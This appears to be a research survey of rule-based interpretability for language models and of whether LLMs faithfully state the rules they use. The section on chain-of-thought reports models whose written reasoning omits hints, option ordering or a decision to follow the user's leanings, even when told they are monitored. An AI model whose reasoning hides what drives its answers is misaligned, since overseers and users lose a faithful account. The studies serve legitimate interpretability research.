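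### Rudin's argument and the problem of text

Part of her argument is about fidelity. An explanation that matched a model on every input could replace the model, so a separate explanation must disagree with it somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one defendant in ten, and no defendant can tell whether it is wrong about them.

As in the "refund" example, an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal record are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

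The fidelity argument is slightly too strong, because it assumes that an explanation covers the whole model. The document rules of Rorseth and colleagues have no exceptions within their range, yet nobody could use one in place of the LLM. Length matters too, since nobody could read the 16-million-line program that Huang and colleagues derived from a small transformer, even though it could replace the transformer almost exactly. The argument does show that a model with no short description can't have a short explanation that is right about everything the model does.

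Rudin also calls it a "myth" that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped more, because the team could spot and correct errors in the data.

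Rudin's claim may not apply to language, because she makes it mainly for data whose features are meaningful on their own, such as age and number of past crimes. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where she hopes to build in only "some forms of interpretability". Text is closer to images in this respect, since the effect of "not" depends on the words around it. There is also some evidence that using rules reduces accuracy on text, since Murdoch and Szlam's phrase rules were clearly less accurate than the LSTM they came from. But those rules imitated a finished network, and a system that learns its own rules might do better.

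### Learning rules for contracts

*Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification* (Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues, 2020) introduces RuleNN, a system that learns rules about the actions sentences describe and uses them to classify the sentences. One rule labels a contract sentence "communication" if the verb is "inform" or "transmit" and the thing acted on is a "notice", as in "Notices may be transmitted electronically, by registered mail."

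A separate parser first lists the actions in each sentence, with their verbs, objects, tenses and so on. RuleNN then has to choose conditions. A choice between conditions is all-or-nothing, but networks learn by small adjustments, so each place in a rule begins as a weighted mixture of all the available conditions. With invented weights, a rule with two places might look like this:

$$(0.9 \times \text{verb} + 0.1 \times \text{future}) \times (0.8 \times \text{notice} + 0.2 \times \text{passive})$$

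Each word stands for 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sentence about notices has the right verb and object and is in the passive voice but not the future tense, so it scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. RuleNN learns 50 such rules per label. A sentence's score is the highest that any of its actions gets from any rule.

After training, a program writes out a plain rule for every combination of conditions that has some weight and fits at least one training sentence. This produced 188 rules for "communication". In the invented example, one of the plain rules would be "future tense and passive voice". A sentence that meets only those two conditions gets a score of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 from the network, but the plain rule would label it "communication". So the readable rules don't exactly match the trained model. *HEIDL* (2019), a companion project, therefore aims for a set of rules without weights,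 in which matching any one rule is enough for the label.

RuleNN's accuracy depended heavily on the task. The scores below summarise precision and recall against the correct labels, averaged over all labels, and a perfect system would score 1:

| Task | RuleNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Contract sentences, nine labels | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Short questions, six types | 0.83 | 0.99 |

These scores depend on ranking sentences, which plain yes-or-no rules can't do, so they presumably belong to the weighted version. The contract result also partly reflects a difference between the training contracts, which all had IBM as a party, and the test contracts, which came from a wider range of companies. Sen and colleagues think the LSTM had learned too much about IBM's wording. They didn't compare RuleNN with BERT, which was already two years old by then.

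Four data scientists then each cut the 188 rules down to six to eight, which took about half an hour. They could also edit the rules. For example, they dropped a future-tense condition that happened to fit IBM's contracts, which let the rule catch more sentences at about the same precision. Sen and colleagues pooled the choices of three people at a time, and three of the four pools beat the LSTM by about 25% on a combined measure of precision and recall. This supports Rudin's point that being able to read a model is valuable, although "communication" was the LSTM's worst label.

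The plain rules alone produce the label, but only after the parser has decided what the sentence contains. In the example, the parser also found an action "register" because of the words "registered mail", which did no harm. But when the parser mistakes the object of a verb, the rule fails for a reason the rule itself doesn't show. Sen and colleagues did not correct such errors.

### A rule with every answer

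RuleNN uses one set of rules for all sentences. A network can also supply a rule with each answer, but then it is important to ask whether the answer came from the rule or the network.

Logic Explained Networks take inputs that people can understand, such as whether each word occurs, and yield a logical formula for each category, for example "('excellent' and not 'broken') or ('love' and 'cheap')". *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (2022) calls these networks "explainable-by-design" but reports that their explanations of single answers tend to be noisy and verbose. Its remedy is to alter the words of the input, much as LIME does, and it reports that the resulting explanations are more faithful than LIME's. Faithfulness has to be measured because the formula is a description of the network, which produces the answer.

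SELOR gives the rule a larger role. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, start with an ordinary deep network and replace its last layer, which would have chosen the label, with one that chooses a rule. The conditions must be true of the text, as "'awesome' occurs at least twice" is of a gushing review. A separate part of the system sees only the rule and predicts the label from it. That prediction is based on how often the rule held in the training data. If $n$ training texts meet the conditions and a share $\hat{p}$ of them have label $y$, then with $K$ possible labels

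$$P(y \mid \text{rule}) \approx \frac{\hat{p}\,n + \beta}{n + K\beta}$$

The system learns the number $\beta$, which keeps its confidence in rare rules from being too high. With $\beta = 1$ and two labels, a rule that held for 18 of 20 reviews gets a confidence of 19/22, or 86%. A rule that covered only two reviews and held for both gets 3/4, or 75%. There are too many possible rules to count cases for each, so a second network learns to estimate $\hat{p}$ and $n$ from a sample of rules.

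Lee and colleagues report that SELOR kept the performance of the deep models it started from, which would answer the objection about accuracy. In SELOR the rule determines the label, but a network that has processed the whole text selects the rule. Suppose a review contains "awesome" twice and also "refund". The network could select the "awesome" rule and get "positive", or a rule about "refund" and get "negative". The reader sees the selected rule but not why the network selected it. The training data limit this choice, since the network can't reach "negative" through a rule that nearly always went with "positive", but most long reviews contain words associated with each label.

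Mihai Surdeanu's group at the University of Arizona has tried both arrangements for relation extraction, the task of finding facts such as who founded which company. In a 2021 system by Tang and Surdeanu, a network labels the relation, and a decoder trained with it writes a readable pattern that does not produce the label. In a 2024 system by Vacareanu, Surdeanu and others, patterns produce the labels, but a network helps decide whether a sentence matches a pattern. A pattern containing "founded" can then also match "set up", but readers can't check that match by looking for the word "founded".

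### Transformers that convert to code

Transformer Programs, introduced by Friedman and colleagues in 2023, go further because the whole network can be turned into Python code. The layers store their results in separate, named variables instead of adding them to a running total. An attention head can compare only one variable at the current position with one at the other positions, and copies a value from the nearest match. A feed-forward layer becomes a lookup table. At the end, each variable raises or lowers the score of each label, and the program outputs the label with the highest score.

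During training, each choice, such as which variable a head reads, is a mix of the alternatives. The mix gradually narrows to one alternative, and the model can then be converted to Python mechanically.

One of these programs finds names in news reports, where "Leeds" might be a city or a football club. The program sorts words into classes that it learned, and one attention head copies the class of the preceding word. If that class is the one containing "at" and "In", the score for the label "location" goes up. The same class contains "Saturday" and "match", so it isn't a grammatical category that a linguist would recognise. A person can still inspect the code, which produces the answer without any other network.

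Friedman and colleagues compared the programs with standard transformers of similar size and with simple methods that look only at single words:

| Task | Transformer Program | Small standard transformer | Single words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news (F-score) | 76.1 | 70.5 | 66.2 |
| Type of question | 85.6% | 88.6% | 74.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 77.9% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
| Subjective or objective | 93.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
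| Topic of news | 90.8% | 91.7% | 89.6% |

The standard transformers were a weak baseline, so matching them doesn't show that the programs lose no accuracy. On film reviews and subjectivity, even a method that ignores word order did slightly better than these transformers. All the models in the comparison learned from the task's own examples and a ready-made set of word vectors, whereas the strong models of 2023 had first been trained on huge amounts of text. BERT had scored above 92 on the full version of the names test in 2018, much higher than the programs did.

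Code that people can run may still be too long to follow. When Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) reran these tests in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, they got a program of 5,520 lines for recognising types of question. Their improved training method cut this to 827 lines, with accuracy falling only from 84.2% to 83.6%. For film reviews, the program shrank from 3,972 lines to 773 and accuracy rose slightly. The shorter programs are no closer to the accuracy of large models.

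Training is a major obstacle because it can fail to find a program that the restricted network is able to represent. Friedman and colleagues knew of a short program for reversing a string, but with strings of up to 16 letters, a network trained from a random start got only about 24% of the letters right. When they set the attention heads and the choice of variables for the lookup table by hand, and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%.

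### What the code reveals about errors

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, returned to these tasks in October 2026 and found that the usual scores had flattered the programs. Earlier work had counted correct tokens. In a sum, one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, so they also counted complete answers:

| Task | Correct tokens | Correct complete answers |
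|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Sharpening choices during training can also reduce accuracy. At one point in training, a network for addition got 90.5% of sums completely right while its choices were still blends, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2%.

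Readable code did help to explain one error. A program that reports how often each symbol occurs in a string had a perfect score on its test set. But a verification tool, which searches for inputs that break a specification, found that the program answered "six" for a string of seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly. But it had no label for "seven", because no training example had needed that answer. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. Few explanations of language systems have led to a repair that could be checked so completely, and this was possible only because the task is tiny.

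The ranking program was harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have listed the symbols from most to least frequent as 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. The code correctly counted four 4s. For the second place in the answer, that count subtracted 8.6 points from the score for "3" and only 1.4 from the score for "4", which was enough to put "4" ahead. Every step is visible and the arithmetic accounts for the error, but nobody would recognise it as a way of ranking things. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke could explain particular answers but did not recover the program's overall method. After they changed the training data and used a larger model, the answer became 4, 1, 1.

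In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) try to get shorter programs by restricting the network further. In their Discrete Transformer, attention can only fetch a number from another position, and each feed-forward unit usually combines just two numbers. A search program then looks for a formula that fits what each unit does, such as "twice the first number plus the second". The resulting code is compact, but it is no longer guaranteed to match the network, because the formulas are fitted to examples of the network's behaviour. The tasks are again algorithmic, such as checking whether the last two bits differ, whereas Transformer Programs also handled real news reports and reviews.

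### Translating a question for a solver

Large language models made another design possible, in which the model translates a question into a formal language and an ordinary program, called a solver, works out the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023) does this for logic puzzles, and Faithful Chain-of-Thought (Lyu and others, 2023) does it for a wider range of problems. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) lists the formal languages used in Faithful Chain-of-Thought as Python, Datalog (a language for deriving facts from rules) and PDDL (a language for planning).

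Suppose a shop's policy is "Customers may return unopened items within 30 days or with a receipt." Ana bought a lamp 12 days ago. She has opened it and has the receipt. May she return it? The system would answer in three steps.

1. **Translation (opaque).** The LLM reads the policy and the question and writes:

```
unopened = False
days = 12
receipt = True
may_return = unopened and (days <= 30 or receipt)
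```

2. **Solving.** The solver finds that "days <= 30 or receipt" is true and "unopened" is false. Both would have to be true, so `may_return` is false.
3. **Reply.** The system turns "false" into "No, Ana may not return the lamp." A fixed template can do this. If an LLM does it, this step is opaque too.

The solver's part is faithful by construction, because its steps are what produce the answer. But the LLM might have put the brackets elsewhere:

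```
may_return = (unopened and days <= 30) or receipt
```

The receipt alone is now enough, so the answer is yes. The solver makes no mistake in either case. *Logic-LM* therefore claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

Ana can at least read the translation and object to the brackets, which she couldn't do if the LLM had answered directly. But the translation doesn't show why the LLM put them there. The LLM may have misread the policy. It also had the question in its input while translating, so it may have favoured one answer and written a formula to match, which is a risk with any reasoning an LLM writes down.

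Accuracy is less of a problem here than for the other systems. In 2023, both methods did better on most of their developers' tests than the same LLMs reasoning step by step in English. The LLM only has to state the problem, and the solver doesn't make mistakes in long chains of logic. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025) keeps the symbols but drops the solver, prompting the LLM to define its terms, translate the question into them and solve it itself. This suits questions that no solver can process, but the LLM's answer is no longer guaranteed to follow from its formulas.

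### Conditions that a network judges

A solver needs conditions that it can evaluate. It can easily check "within 30 days", but many questions about language can't be reduced to conditions like that. For example, a system that labels reviews might use the rule *if a review contains praise and sounds sarcastic, label it negative*. No list of words can determine whether "Great, another lamp that lasted a whole week!" sounds sarcastic, so the designer uses a neural network to evaluate that condition.

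The rule still produces the label, and anyone can follow it. But suppose the network has learned to treat any praise with an exclamation mark as sarcasm. The system will label "Great lamp!" negative and give sarcasm as the reason. Like the shop's original classifier, it bases its decisions about praise on punctuation, and the readable rule makes this harder to suspect.

Moving the network into a condition still helps somewhat. "Does this sound sarcastic?" is a narrower question than "What label should this get?", and the shop can test it separately by asking people to judge a few hundred reviews and comparing their answers with the network's. The shop can also replace that condition without changing the others. But the chance of an error grows with each such condition in a rule. If a rule needs three judgments, each correct 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are correct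 only 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time.

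## Rules that a language model states about itself

The easiest way to get a readable rule is to ask the model for one. For example, a shop that uses an LLM to label its reviews could ask it what makes a review negative, and the LLM might reply that it looks for customers who want their money back. This reply is easy to understand, but it may not describe how the LLM labels reviews. LLMs learn from a lot of text in which people explain their judgments, so the LLM could produce a sensible reply even if it labels reviews some other way.

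### Testing a stated rule

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested such replies with rules they had chosen themselves. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a rule, such as "the text contains the word 'frog'", and show the model several dozen texts labelled by it.
2. Check that the model labels further texts correctly, including altered ones.
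3. Ask the model to state the rule.
4. Compare the statement with the labels the model gives to new and altered texts.

The texts in this test are strings of five unconnected words. Suppose a model states the rule as "True if the text contains the word 'frog'", and gives these (invented) labels:

| Text | Stated rule predicts | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| coal frog leaf lamp pear | True | True |
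| coal rain leaf lamp pear | False | False |
| river snow frog bird silk (new) | True | True |
| coal toad leaf lamp pear (altered) | False | False |
| coal bullfrog leaf lamp pear (altered) | False | True |

Although the statement matches the researchers' chosen rule word for word and fits every ordinary text, it is wrong about this model, which reacts to the letters "frog" even inside a longer word. Step 2 is meant to catch such cases. If a model fails on altered texts, it isn't following the chosen rule, and the researchers no longer have a correct answer to compare its statement with.

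Real models make this mistake. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to classify a medical note as urgent whenever it mentioned a code word. Models with at least three billion parameters generally followed this rule, with overall rates of 85% to 96%. But when the code word appeared only inside a longer word, such as "velvetwood", they were right 28% to 31% of the time.

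Altered texts also help to define the rule, since someone who has seen only lower-case examples can't tell whether "FROG" counts. Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered half of the examples they showed each model, then tested it on kinds of alteration it hadn't seen. Even perfect labels wouldn't fully establish which rule a model uses. As they point out, a model that seems to check whether a text contains "lizard" might be checking whether it contains either "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk".

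### GPT-3 and GPT-4

Sherburn and colleagues did most of this work by June 2023, on OpenAI's models of the time. They had 29 kinds of rule, and scored each model on the three kinds it classified best:

| Model | Ordinary texts labelled correctly | Altered texts labelled correctly | Right choice between two statements | Correct statement in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
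| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

GPT-3 labelled texts nearly as well as GPT-4 but could hardly ever state the rule. Even when it only had to choose between two statements, it did no better than guessing. GPT-4's 72% is a large improvement, but it covers only the three kinds of rule that were easiest for it.

The researchers then trained GPT-3 further, until it correctly labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered texts for ten kinds of rule. When they asked it to state the rules, it got none of 200 right. They also trained it on correct statements of nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each kind in turn. It still got no rules right for seven of the ten kinds, and got more than 15% right for only one. The researchers acknowledge that ten kinds of rule gave the model little variety to learn from, and that a better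 training method might have worked.

A wrong statement of the rule is stronger evidence about faithfulness than a right one, because GPT-4 could have worked out the right rule from the labelled examples it was given, as an outsider would, without any access to how it was choosing labels. Sherburn and colleagues therefore call success on their test necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

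Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this test on models from 2025 or 2026, but several newer experiments also compare stated rules with behaviour.

### Stating a rule and then applying it

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave GPT-4 a harder version of the task. GPT-4 saw small sets of objects, described in phrases such as "medium blue rectangle", and learned which objects counted as "wudsy", a made-up word. For each new set, it had to state the rule and then label the objects. To calculate which labels each stated rule implied, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to turn the rules into Python code, which they corrected by hand.

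| | Rules about an object's own properties | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 34 | 78 |
| GPT-4's labels that agreed with its stated rule | 96% | 96% (sample of rules) |
| Earlier correct labels that the stated rule explained | 90% | 77% (sample of rules) |
| Final statements equivalent to the true rule | 44% | 0% |

GPT-4's answers nearly always followed the rule it stated, but that rule was often wrong. In one case, the true rule was that everything is "wudsy" except circles that aren't blue. GPT-4's final rule was "rectangle or triangle", which fit 93% of the labels it had received but left out blue circles. For rules such as "same color as another object", it combined properties of earlier examples instead of comparing objects.

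Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the 96% agreement is that GPT-4's statements and labels come from a common internal representation. But GPT-4 wrote each rule before the labels, so it may instead have read its own statement and applied it. Asking for a statement also seems to have changed the labels: on the simpler rules, accuracy late in the task was 99% without a statement and 93% with one. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4 labels objects when nobody asks for a rule.

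Loo and colleagues could not compare these statements with people's. Their human data came from a 2016 experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, who had asked participants to describe their rules. The descriptions were generally much vaguer than the rules people seemed to be using, so Piantadosi and colleagues neither reported nor analysed them.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) includes rules stated by people as well as by models. The study used 480 puzzles in which a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, states the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The models were o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. The models' answers fit their stated rules in over 90% of the cases examined, although each model gave the rule and the answer together.

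About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numbers, stated a rule about the second-smallest of the least frequent values, and this happened to give the right answer. Such a rule may be completely faithful to the method the model used, even though the method is odd. The comparison with people is rough, because they saw pictures instead of numbers and about 19% of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

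### Rules that newer models state and break

In *When to Call an Apple Red* (April 2026), Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues asked each model what share of an object must be red for it to count as red. They then asked it the colour of objects in line drawings that were between 0% and 100% coloured in, which covered both sides of the model's stated limit. A model that sets the limit at 50% should call an apple that is 40% red "white".

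GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases with objects that have a typical colour. In one reply it set a limit of 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and answered "red". Models followed their rules more often for plain shapes, which have no typical colour. At equal amounts of visible colour, the difference was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 25 and 32 for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. The stated limits also rose with the amount of colour in the picture, from 30% to over 60% for Qwen, so the models were partly fitting the rule to the picture.

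The paper's subtitle, which says that humans follow their rules, overstates the result. The 173 participants set an average limit of 60% when asked beforehand, but began calling objects coloured at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this gap to people's tendency to overestimate coloured areas. They found people over 80% consistent with limits inferred from their choices, but that is an easier standard than the limits people stated. GPT-5, Haiku 4.5 and Qwen also overestimated the coloured share, so the same explanation could partly apply to them, but not to GPT-5-mini or Opus 4.6, whose estimates were accurate. The clearer difference between people and the models is that people treated apples and plain shapes alike.

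When a model breaks a rule it stated, its report isn't necessarily false, because the model may have failed to carry the rule out. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) gives an example. The researchers told Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, exactly how to decide whether all the numbers in a list are positive: assume they are, read from left to right, and change the answer at the first counterexample. This helped with short and moderately long lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew.

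### What written reasoning leaves out

Many LLMs write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that this reasoning can omit what drove the answer, even though it reads like an explanation. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct one was always "(A)". According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose "(A)" on new questions and argued for it in detail even when it was wrong, without ever mentioning the order.

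Models trained specifically to reason have done better, though still poorly. In a 2025 experiment that gave models hints such as "the answer is C", Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this kind of test to 12 open-weight models and found that the acknowledgment rate depends on the model's design, its training and the kind of hint.

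A measurement from August 2026 covers much newer models. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each model gave its view on a question, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, after seeing evidence of the user's own leanings. Some of this evidence was in the user's message, and some was in material that a software tool had returned, such as emails. The researchers counted an omission when the answer followed the user's leanings but the reasoning didn't record a decision to do so:

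$$\text{omissions} = \text{share that follow} \times (1 - \text{share of those that record it})$$

If half of the answers follow the user's leanings and 60% of those record the decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the user's leanings without recording it.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's leanings from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a summary. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. An LLM judged whether the models had recorded the decision. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same main pattern.

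Omissions also occur without planted evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations by changing the input, reports cases in which the reasoning contains nothing false but still doesn't let a reader predict what the model will do. How often this happens is hard to measure. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that two tests of faithfulness could give substantially different results for which of a model's explanations of its own answers were the most faithful.

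### Training a model to describe itself

If models don't describe themselves accurately when asked, perhaps they can learn to. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- What kind of text activates this feature?
- If activity from a run on "Rome is the capital of" replaces part of the activity on "Paris is the capital of", does the next word change, and to what?
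- If the words "Hint: B" disappear from this question, does the answer change, and to what?

For the last two, the researchers could run the experiment on the target and use the result as the correct answer. These answers are small if-then claims about a single input. For the features, they used existing free-text descriptions written by an LLM. In each case they trained a copy of the target, and for comparison a different model, on the same questions and answers:

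| Question | Trained copy of the target | Different model, trained | Copy without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions (similarity to the reference, out of 100) | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Replaced activity (answers completely correct) | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Removed hint (answers completely correct) | 83% | 58% | 9% |

The target model was Llama-3.1-8B for the question about features and Qwen3-8B for the other two questions. Each also served as the "different model" when the other was the target. Training clearly helped. Without it, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it changed the answer in about half.

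### Privileged access

Li and colleagues interpret the copy's advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than other models can. The copy beat the different model on all three questions and needed little training data. With 0.8% of the feature descriptions, it reached 71% of its final similarity score, compared with 35% for Qwen.

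However, close relatives of the target described its features just as well. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, and a version of the target trained to follow instructions both scored 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but this rose to 74 when the researchers first fitted a translation from the target's internal numbers to its own. Similarity in how the explainer and the target represent information seems to matter for this question, as Li and colleagues also suggest, but the two don't have to be the same model.

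The result for hints has another possible explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, because the two answers will usually be the same. Llama's answer would often be different. This gives the copy an advantage over Llama, but a model could have that advantage without being able to observe how it reaches its answers.

The trained copy also isn't quite explaining itself, because training changes the copy but its answers describe the original model. Li and colleagues accept this because they want to explain existing models. The reference descriptions of features also limit what the copy can learn. When the researchers examined 100 of the copy's descriptions that received the lowest score, they blamed poor reference descriptions for about 44% and the copy itself for only about 27%, apart from features that were almost never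 active.

The target models in these experiments had eight or nine billion parameters, and each question concerned one feature or one input. Finding a general rule would require many such answers. For example, the shop could ask a trained copy of its LLM which phrases in a thousand reviews would change the label if removed, and look for a pattern. It could then delete those phrases from a sample of reviews to see whether the labels change. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of check whenever the stakes are high.

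## Whether people understand and use rules correctly

Researchers often assume that people can read if-then rules and use them correctly. The experiments that tested this measured whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict the model's output from it, and whether they make better decisions with it. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A shop manager might find the "refund" rule convincing but be bad at guessing which reviews the classifier will label negative. Another might guess the labels well but still accept them when they are wrong. Most of the experiments used tables of facts about people, cities or mushrooms instead of text, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

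### Predicting a model's answers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students looked at some of a model's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted its answers to new cases. The explanations were either anchors or LIME's weighted sums. Two of the tasks used tables, one about people's incomes and one about reoffending, and the third used questions about pictures. Students could choose "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. These are the results for the income model after one explanation:

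| | No explanation | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when they made a prediction | 55% | 68% | 100% |
| Cases in which they made a prediction | 80% | 89% | 43% |
| Correct predictions as a share of all cases | 44% | 61% | 43% |
| Seconds per prediction | 30 | 29 | 13 |

With an anchor, students were faster and made no mistakes, but they made a prediction less than half as often as with LIME. Students using LIME therefore predicted more cases correctly overall (the third row, which multiplies the first two), as they did in every other comparison in the study. Anchors are better when a wrong prediction is harmful and making no prediction is acceptable. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

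Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a stricter test that included text. They balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong. Otherwise, if a model is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the explanation and just works out the correct label will predict the model's output 90% of the time. Participants had to answer every question, so very narrow rules gained no advantage. Participants made predictions after seeing 16 examples without explanations, then again after seeing the same examples with explanations.

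The participants were 32 undergraduates, and the text model classified the sentiment of film reviews. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the model's answers. Anchors raised this by 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the true effect could be a useful gain or a real loss. The gain was likely small in part because an anchor for one review seldom applies to another.

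LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11 points on a table of incomes but by 1 point on the reviews. A method that explains an answer by showing a similar case helped people predict what the model would do after an edit to the input. That gain and LIME's gain on the income table were the only statistically significant ones among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped with edited inputs. Participants gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of all the methods, which brought no clear improvement.

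### Predicting a feature inside a language model

Boggust and colleagues asked whether people can predict a feature of GPT-2 small from its semantic regex. They recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation and chose 12 features that had accurate descriptions both as regexes and as free text. Each expert saw three regexes and three free-text descriptions, all for different features. For each one, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the feature's activity on the three phrases, the score is

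$$\max(a_1, a_2, a_3) - a_{\text{near miss}}$$

Average scores were at least as high with the regex as with free text for 9 of the 12 features. One feature was active on times followed by "p.m." Everyone who saw its regex, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who saw the free text thought it meant any time in the evening and left "p.m." out. Free text could also mislead by adding detail. The description of a feature for "expected to" mentioned anticipation of future events, so one expert offered a sentence about the phrase itself as a near miss, but that sentence strongly activated the feature.

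Free text did substantially better for two features, because their regexes were accurate but too brief. One of these features responds to days of the week within full sentences. Its regex, `[:field days of the week:]`, left out that context, so many experts wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The free text mentioned days "indicating specific events", which led experts to write longer phrases that activated the feature more.

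The overall advantage is uncertain. Each average rests on about six people, and if the two formats were equally good and never tied, regexes would still win at least 9 of 12 comparisons about 7% of the time. The study also excluded features with inaccurate descriptions, so it tests the format rather than the descriptions people would usually get. Boggust and colleagues intended it mainly to provide qualitative insight. The study suggests that experts need little training to read the notation, since they had only a short introduction and one example.

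### What slows readers down

Programs usually make rules more readable by shortening them. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether length matters most. They recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions. Participants used handwritten rules to choose or check meals and medicines for imaginary aliens, so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They also judged whether a change in the alien's situation would make a recommendation right or wrong.

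| Addition to the rules | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One newly defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One item in the "then" part | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either setting. New concepts had by far the largest effect, and naming them slowed participants down. For example, a rule set might define "upset customer" as someone who mentions a refund or a broken product, then use that name in two later rules. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when rules like these repeated the full definition instead. A name might still save time if it occurred in twenty rules, but Lage and colleagues didn't test that.

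None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, probably because participants had been told to put accuracy before speed. Participants rated the slower rules as harder to use, but they were online workers paid per task, so they had another reason to dislike rules that took longer. New concepts could be a problem for rules about features inside a network, because nearly every condition may introduce one.

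### Longer rules can seem more plausible

People do not necessarily find a short rule more believable. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed online workers 158 pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. The rules were about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule, usually with similar coverage and precision. In one pair, both rules predicted that a mushroom was edible, one from its smell alone and the other from four conditions about its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

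Across 1,002 judgments of plausibility, people tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and cities, but length made no significant difference for rules about accidents and films. The participants didn't have to predict anything with the rules.

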